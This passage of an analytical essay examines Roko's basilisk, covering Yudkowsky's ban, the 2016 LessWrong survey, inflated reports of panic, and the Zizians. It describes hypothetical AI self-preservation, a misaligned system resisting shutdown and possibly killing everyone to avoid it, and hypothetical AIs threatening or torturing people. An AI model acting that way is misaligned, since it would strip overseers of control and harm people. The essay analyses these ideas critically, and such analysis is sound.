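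Some later violence is harder to dismiss, including killings linked to the Zizians, a small group from the rationalist fringe. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Religion News Service reported that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky responded that "only law can prevent extinction". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson.

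If fear of AI did drive the attack, it was the ordinary fear that the machines will kill everyone. Someone who believed Roko's argument and gave in to it would instead want to help OpenAI, or at least send it money. The basilisk, the belief that critics find most ridiculous, is therefore a poor guide to the acts they have most reason to fear.

Brennan's description of their own social life also fits badly with the usual picture of a cult. They told Religion News Service that they regularly go to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Some of their friends work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and others they know think Anthropic is part of the problem. A group can be apocalyptic, inbred and very strange without having an agreed doctrine or a leader everyone obeys. Torres would answer that quarrels within a family are often vicious,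 and Brennan half agrees, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. Such quarrels support the claim that the groups have similar ideas, but they are much weaker evidence that any of the groups controls its members.

### How critics use the story now

Critics apply the basilisk to people with opposite goals. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (October 2025) links it to Thiel and other rich backers of AI, who supposedly hope to become digital gods by paying for enough research. That same month, Watkins used it in the New Statesman against Yudkowsky, who wants to stop that research.

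Watkins's article mentions the basilisk in only one sentence. It cites Musk and Grimes's joke about it, along with Thiel's early funding of MIRI and Altman's suggestion that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, as evidence that "the worst people in the world already admire this guy". Watkins then describes rationalists and their offshoots as "an often racist cult". The main argument, though, is that Yudkowsky has never accepted that people die, and that his whole career is a response to mortality. Watkins quotes Yudkowsky's raw and moving words about the brother he lost in 2004, and describes Yudkowsky's AI as God as "the biggest and most powerful superhero".

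This may be a perceptive account of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't bear on whether his argument is right. People often study a disease because it killed someone they loved, and we can't judge their results by their motives. Watkins seems to accept this, saying near the end, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". The AI in Yudkowsky's recent book is also an odd sort of god, since by Watkins's own account it has no dealings with humanity except to wipe it out. Roko's AI, by contrast, cares intensely about what each donor did with their income.

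Carl Brown, who publishes as Internet of Bugs, makes an argument from the basilisk that does not require anyone to believe in it. In a passage quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (July 2026), he accepts that some people who fear AI reject every version of the story, but he thinks it is "still indicative of the powers that rationalists ascribe" to a superintelligence. He adds that outsiders who hear the story keep an impression of an impossibly powerful machine, even when told not to take the torture seriously.

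Brown has a point about the powers. Rationalists could discuss Roko's post only because many of them thought a future AI might be able to copy a dead person's mind. But an AI could be dangerous without raising the dead. It would need to be better than people at things they already do, such as planning, persuading and breaking into computers. Finding simulated resurrection absurd is not yet a reason to find these abilities absurd. The complaint about the impression the story leaves is fair, but critics have done a good deal of the retelling.

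### What remains if the basilisk goes

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, explicitly draws a conclusion about policy from the religious form of AI warnings. Thelot sets out six stages of a typical end-times story: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. Thelot argues that the warnings about AI fit this pattern, and that the similarity indicates that they are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

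But the pattern also fits real dangers. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. That story would follow the same stages whether or not an asteroid was coming, so we can't use the stages to decide whether to prepare for one. The pattern also fits AI only loosely. Thelot takes the prophecy and the paradise from optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the threat from pessimists such as Yudkowsky, whose forecast for a world that builds superintelligence soon includes no paradise.

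Thelot has better evidence in a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse. So many failures are a decent reason to start out doubting the next prediction, but they can't show that it is false, partly because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarianism to theological polemics of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that history is right, it doesn't refute their criticism, just as Thelot's history doesn't refute the case for AI risk.

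Comparing the premises of the two arguments is a direct way to test the step. The ordinary case for AI risk, as both Brennan and Thelot describe it, is that developers may build extremely capable systems without knowing how to give them goals that match people's. Such a system would resist being switched off because it could not reach its goals once off, and it might kill everyone to prevent a shutdown.

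| Premise | Roko's basilisk | Ordinary case for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI far more capable than people | Needed | Needed |
| People cannot stop it once it acts | Needed | Needed |
| Its builders fail to give it the goals they intended | No: they succeed, and it wants to help humanity | Needed |
| It resists being switched off, to protect its goals | Not needed | Needed |
| People today can predict its policy well enough to feel threatened | Needed | Not needed |
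| It has a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed | Needed | Not needed |
| It can recreate the dead, and a copy is the same person | Needed for donors who have died | Not needed |

Nothing in the right-hand column depends on the basilisk. Roko's argument failed because of its premises about prediction and punishment, which the ordinary case doesn't use. What goes wrong is also different, since Roko imagined builders who succeed and the ordinary case is about builders who fail. Someone who thinks machines will never become so capable can reject both arguments, but has to support that view with facts about machines. Brennan likewise traces the disagreement with Torres to beliefs about what AI might do, since someone who thinks it might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

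Torres, the leading critic to compare AI-risk thinking to an apocalyptic cult, still takes the danger seriously. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build artificial general intelligence would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

A critic could still use the basilisk as evidence about rationalists' judgement. If they fell for an argument as bad as Roko's, outsiders should trust their other conclusions less, at least where outsiders can't check the reasoning. This is a fair way to treat any source of advice, but the criticism works only if many rationalists did fall for the argument.

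## Did rationalists believe it, and have critics misreported them?

Yudkowsky's ban kept LessWrong's users from answering this on their own forum for five years. Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, gave the fullest reply in October 2015, when the forum published its own page on the affair. He wrote that anyone with a few points from other users could post on LessWrong, that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that outsiders had inferred a panic from the ban. He added that writers kept calling the basilisk an argument "used" to make people donate, but none had cited anyone using it that way.

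Bensinger also complained that retellings had reversed Roko's conclusion. Roko claimed that an AI built on CEV would torture people who did not help enough. Someone who accepts that claim could decide to obey the future AI or to build something else, and Roko wanted something else built. But the website Outer Places reported him as claiming that everyone should work to appease an omnipotent AI, and Business Insider gave the moral as "You better help the robots make the world a better place". The reversed version sounds like extortion, and accusing a forum's users of threatening people for money is much more serious than saying that one of them once posted a bad argument.

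This is right about the comments but slightly oversimplifies the post. The post offered the lottery ticket as a way for frightened donors to satisfy the AI, and Roko made his clearest statement against CEV only after somebody objected. Someone who read only the post could have taken it as advice on living with the threat. Roko may also have changed his mind. The organiser of a 2016 community survey heard second-hand that Roko had come to see the basilisk as a good thing, because people could also trade with a future AI for rewards. If so, he moved somewhat closer to the view that careless journalists had already attributed to him.

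### What Yudkowsky says he was thinking

Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit on 7 August 2014, three weeks after Slate's article. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko out of shock that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture whoever knew of it, had posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said it was obvious to him that no AI built on CEV would do this, but he had immediately thought of the whole family of similar threats and could not rule out that some variant might work. He said he deleted the post because nobody gained anything by reading about such threats.

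By 2014 Yudkowsky had an obvious reason to tell the story this way, so his account needs checking against his furious comment of 2010. Parts of the comment fit well. He warned of "distant superintelligences" in general and never said that a CEV-based AI would be the blackmailer. He even suggested that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel out the effect of any real blackmail, which would protect the donors. He also already doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to put themselves in danger.

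Other parts fit less well. Yudkowsky never called Roko's version wrong in the comment. He told puzzled readers that Roko had just done something that potentially gave superintelligences a stronger motive for evil. He was describing the post itself and did not mention unknown variants. He also became more confident over time. In 2010 he was unsure whether he knew the "sufficient detail". In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

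The 2014 account is tidier than the comment, but the two don't contradict each other. Yudkowsky thought that some argument like Roko's might be dangerous to think about, a belief many outsiders will find strange. Critics who say this are reporting him accurately, but those who say he believed Roko's AI would punish him have no evidence. The 2014 account is more credible because he said he was still withholding some of his objections, in case the ones he gave had a flaw that somebody could repair. If he had only wanted to rescue his reputation, he would have published all of them.

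LessWrong users argued under Bensinger's post about whether the precaution was sensible. One compared Yudkowsky to a programmer who can find no security hole in some code but adds safeguards anyway. Another answered that a programmer in that position should get as many people as possible to examine the code, and the ban had prevented that kind of scrutiny.

### The 2016 survey

The community could have had numbers much earlier. When Scott Alexander was preparing the 2012 census, some users asked him to include a question about the basilisk. He wrote that he wanted "to avoid beating a dead basilisk". One user replied that critics would keep bringing it up anyway, and that without the question the community could never show how many people disagreed with the ban.

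The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey finally asked about the basilisk, and did so at length because its organiser thought one or two questions would only feed speculation. It ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 responses from LessWrong and the blogs around it. About 2,080 people said whether they knew the thought experiment. Of these, 73.2% knew it, 7.6% had only heard of it and 19.2% had never heard of it. Between 1,469 and 1,611 people answered the main questions about it.

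| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

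The organiser had expected no more than a couple of per cent of respondents to call the argument correct, and the actual figure, 5.1%, was the survey's biggest surprise. Some of those answers were probably noise. A small share of people will say yes to almost anything in a poll. Alexander called this share the "lizardman constant", after a survey in which 4% of Americans agreed that lizard people control society. Eight of the 75 people who called the argument correct had also said they did not know what the basilisk was. The organiser regretted leaving out a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, to help measure how many answers were jokes or mistakes.

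A critic could fairly add the 339 to the 75 and report that 28% of respondents saw something right in the argument, as long as the critic also reported the rest of their answer. Someone could have chosen the middle option because they thought Roko reasoned validly from false premises, or because they thought no human knows enough about a superintelligence for the threat to work.

It is hard to count even the 75 who thought Roko was right as believers. If he was right, thinking about his argument is dangerous because of how the AI would reason. Yet only about half of the 75 said that thought experiments like this one are dangerous for reasons of decision theory. Of the 1,509 people who answered that question, 199 (13%) saw such a danger, whether or not they also saw a social one. That is well over twice the share who thought Roko was right. So some people on the forum, though not many, shared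 Yudkowsky's position that the argument fails but similar ones might be dangerous.

The survey's figures on worry need recomputing. Its write-up says that of all the people who worried about the basilisk, 93.8% did so for no more than an hour. That percentage includes the 714 who had not worried at all. Without them, 804 people remain:

| Longest spell of worry | People | Share of the 804 |
|---|---|---|
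| A few seconds | 237 | 29% |
| A minute | 298 | 37% |
| An hour | 176 | 22% |
| One to three days | 68 | 8% |
| A week or longer | 25 | 3% |

So 711 people, or 88%, worried for an hour or less. The correction makes the picture slightly worse for the rationalists. It also reveals that 804 people gave a length of time for their worry, though only 331 said they had ever felt any anxiety. Many were presumably counting time spent thinking about the puzzle. A tiny number of people suffered badly. Six reported worrying for nine months or more, four of them for years.

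The survey also allowed a rough test of the quip in Slate that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it. The difference was much larger for respondents with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder. This makes sense, because people with these disorders struggle with the habit of going back to a frightening thought to make sure it is false, and the basilisk can trigger that habit.

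People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. Their gifts came to roughly $6,600, about 5% of everything respondents reported giving, which matched their 5% share of respondents. People who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate, but their most common donation was $10, whereas Roko's AI demanded their entire disposable income. The most likely explanation is that people who take AI risk seriously are more apt both to support MIRI and to have worried briefly about the basilisk. The organiser warned that a single liar could distort the totals. These figures are still the closest anyone has come to testing the claim that MIRI depended on the story for money, and they give it little support.

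We can't infer from any of this what LessWrong users felt in July 2010, because the respondents chose to take part, nearly six years had passed, and anyone the basilisk had frightened away from the community was unlikely to respond. Some answers are also doubtful, since 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's own post, which was online for less than four hours. Many of them must have meant a copy. No better survey is available. Later censuses were far smaller, with about 300 responses in 2017, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023, according to *2023 survey results* (2024), and none of them seems to have repeated the basilisk questions.

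The survey rules out the strongest versions of both stories. RationalWiki's "Yes they really do believe that" was wrong about most rationalists, and any rationalist who says that nobody took the idea seriously is also wrong. Auerbach's more careful claim in Slate, that at least some members accepted everything the basilisk requires, was probably true, although his only evidence was the ban. Sandifer's 2016 concession that few people had been frightened fits the survey results better than anything else a critic has written.

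### From nightmares to nervous breakdowns

One claim about the frightened readers grew as it passed from source to source.

| Where it appeared | Who suffered | What they suffered | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's post, 2010 | One person at SIAI | "terrible nightmares" | Roko's, second-hand |
| Yudkowsky's deletion notice | "at least some readers" | "actual psychological damage" | Yudkowsky's |
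| New York Observer, 2012 | One reader | A nervous breakdown | "rumor has it" |
| Wikipedia's article on LessWrong | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns | Yudkowsky's, supposedly |

A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three citations for the last version and found that none of them supported it. The administrator traced the claim back through the Observer's rumour to Roko's remark about nightmares, and called the result a game of telephone. That account is mostly right, but it leaves out the second row, where Yudkowsky told the public that the post had damaged some of its readers. "Nervous breakdowns" is an inflated paraphrase of his words, so the exaggeration came partly from him.

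The sentence was hard to remove. One participant in the discussion insisted that it stay until someone produced an explicit denial from Yudkowsky. The former administrator replied that this reversed Wikipedia's rules, under which editors need good evidence to add a claim but can remove one by showing that such evidence is lacking. Wikipedia's current article on the basilisk is more careful, and says that people later dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential.

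Bensinger called this kind of growth citogenesis, a word from a 2011 strip in xkcd, the webcomic that later joked about the basilisk. In the strip, somebody adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, a hurried writer repeats it, and Wikipedia then cites the writer. The reports of breakdowns fit the term only loosely, because they passed from one source to the next without an earlier source citing a later one as support. The claim about fundraising fits a little better, since Bensinger thought other sites had picked it up from RationalWiki's introduction.

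### David Gerard's part in it

Some rationalists make the stronger charge that David Gerard created circular sourcing on purpose. Gerard helped to run RationalWiki, was also an administrator on Wikipedia, and edited Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. His accusers say that he would write something damaging on RationalWiki, wait for a journalist to repeat it, and then cite the journalist on Wikipedia as an independent source. Wikipedia's editors eventually barred him from editing about Scott Alexander, which suggests that people outside the quarrel also thought he was too close to it.

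His three roles show that what looked like several separate sources came from only a few people, but they don't show that he invented anything about the basilisk. Nobody in the dispute over the "breakdowns" sentence established that he had written it, and the rumour it was based on came from a newspaper. If he, as her editor, wanted Sandifer to exaggerate the panic, he failed, since she played it down in the month she was raising money for the book.

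Gerard and his fellow editors also have a good defence. Whatever the faults of their introduction, they gave frightened readers reasons to stop worrying when those running Yudkowsky's forum would not, and their copy of the deleted post lets anyone check what Roko wrote.

Many rationalists read Roko's argument on RationalWiki, a site run by their critics. In the 2016 survey, 314 people said they had read it there, almost as many as named Roko's post and more than the 234 who named LessWrong's own wiki.

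### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, the blogger the Zizians are named after, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that the basilisk frightened nobody. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. On her blog, she wrote that she had come to expect "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" to torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world.

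This threat differs from Roko's. Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to bring it about, so a person who gave in to it would donate everything to SIAI. LaSota's AIs are hostile and punish someone for working against them, so a person who gave in to them would stop trying to make AI safe. But both threats depend on the idea that a machine that does not yet exist can have a reason to threaten people now, and both are aimed at people who take AI risk seriously.

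LaSota's fear is therefore a variant of the basilisk, and Yudkowsky said he was worried about variants because one might give a real AI a motive. The blog describes someone tormented by the idea of a variant, with no AI involved. That is closer to the first reason Yudkowsky gave for the ban in 2010, that the post might give people horrible nightmares. He was right about that, though the ban was a poor remedy.

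The group's later history makes it tempting to link that fear to violence. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes the Zizians as a cultlike group linked to six deaths. The Maryland prosecution is a gun case and was still pending in November 2026. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania have charged another member, Michelle Zajko, with the first-degree murder of her parents (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted over the shooting of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Her lawyer complained in July 2026 that prosecutors had shared only limited evidence after 18 months, according to *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). A hearing that September was the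 first in her case for more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

These are accusations, and LaSota's blog post, which describes one person's fear, does not explain any of the deaths. Someone who acted on that fear would have given up on saving the world, and would have found in it no reason to shoot a border guard or kill anyone's parents.

Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that runs workshops on reasoning, gave a more troubling explanation when the New York Times asked about the Zizians. She pointed to an "all-or-nothing" way of thinking, in which AI either solves every problem or kills everybody, and said this was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Salamon has spent years at the centre of the community, which makes this a larger admission than anything in the argument over Roko's post. Only 75 people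 in the survey called the basilisk correct, but the expectation she described is common among rationalists who have never worried about the basilisk.
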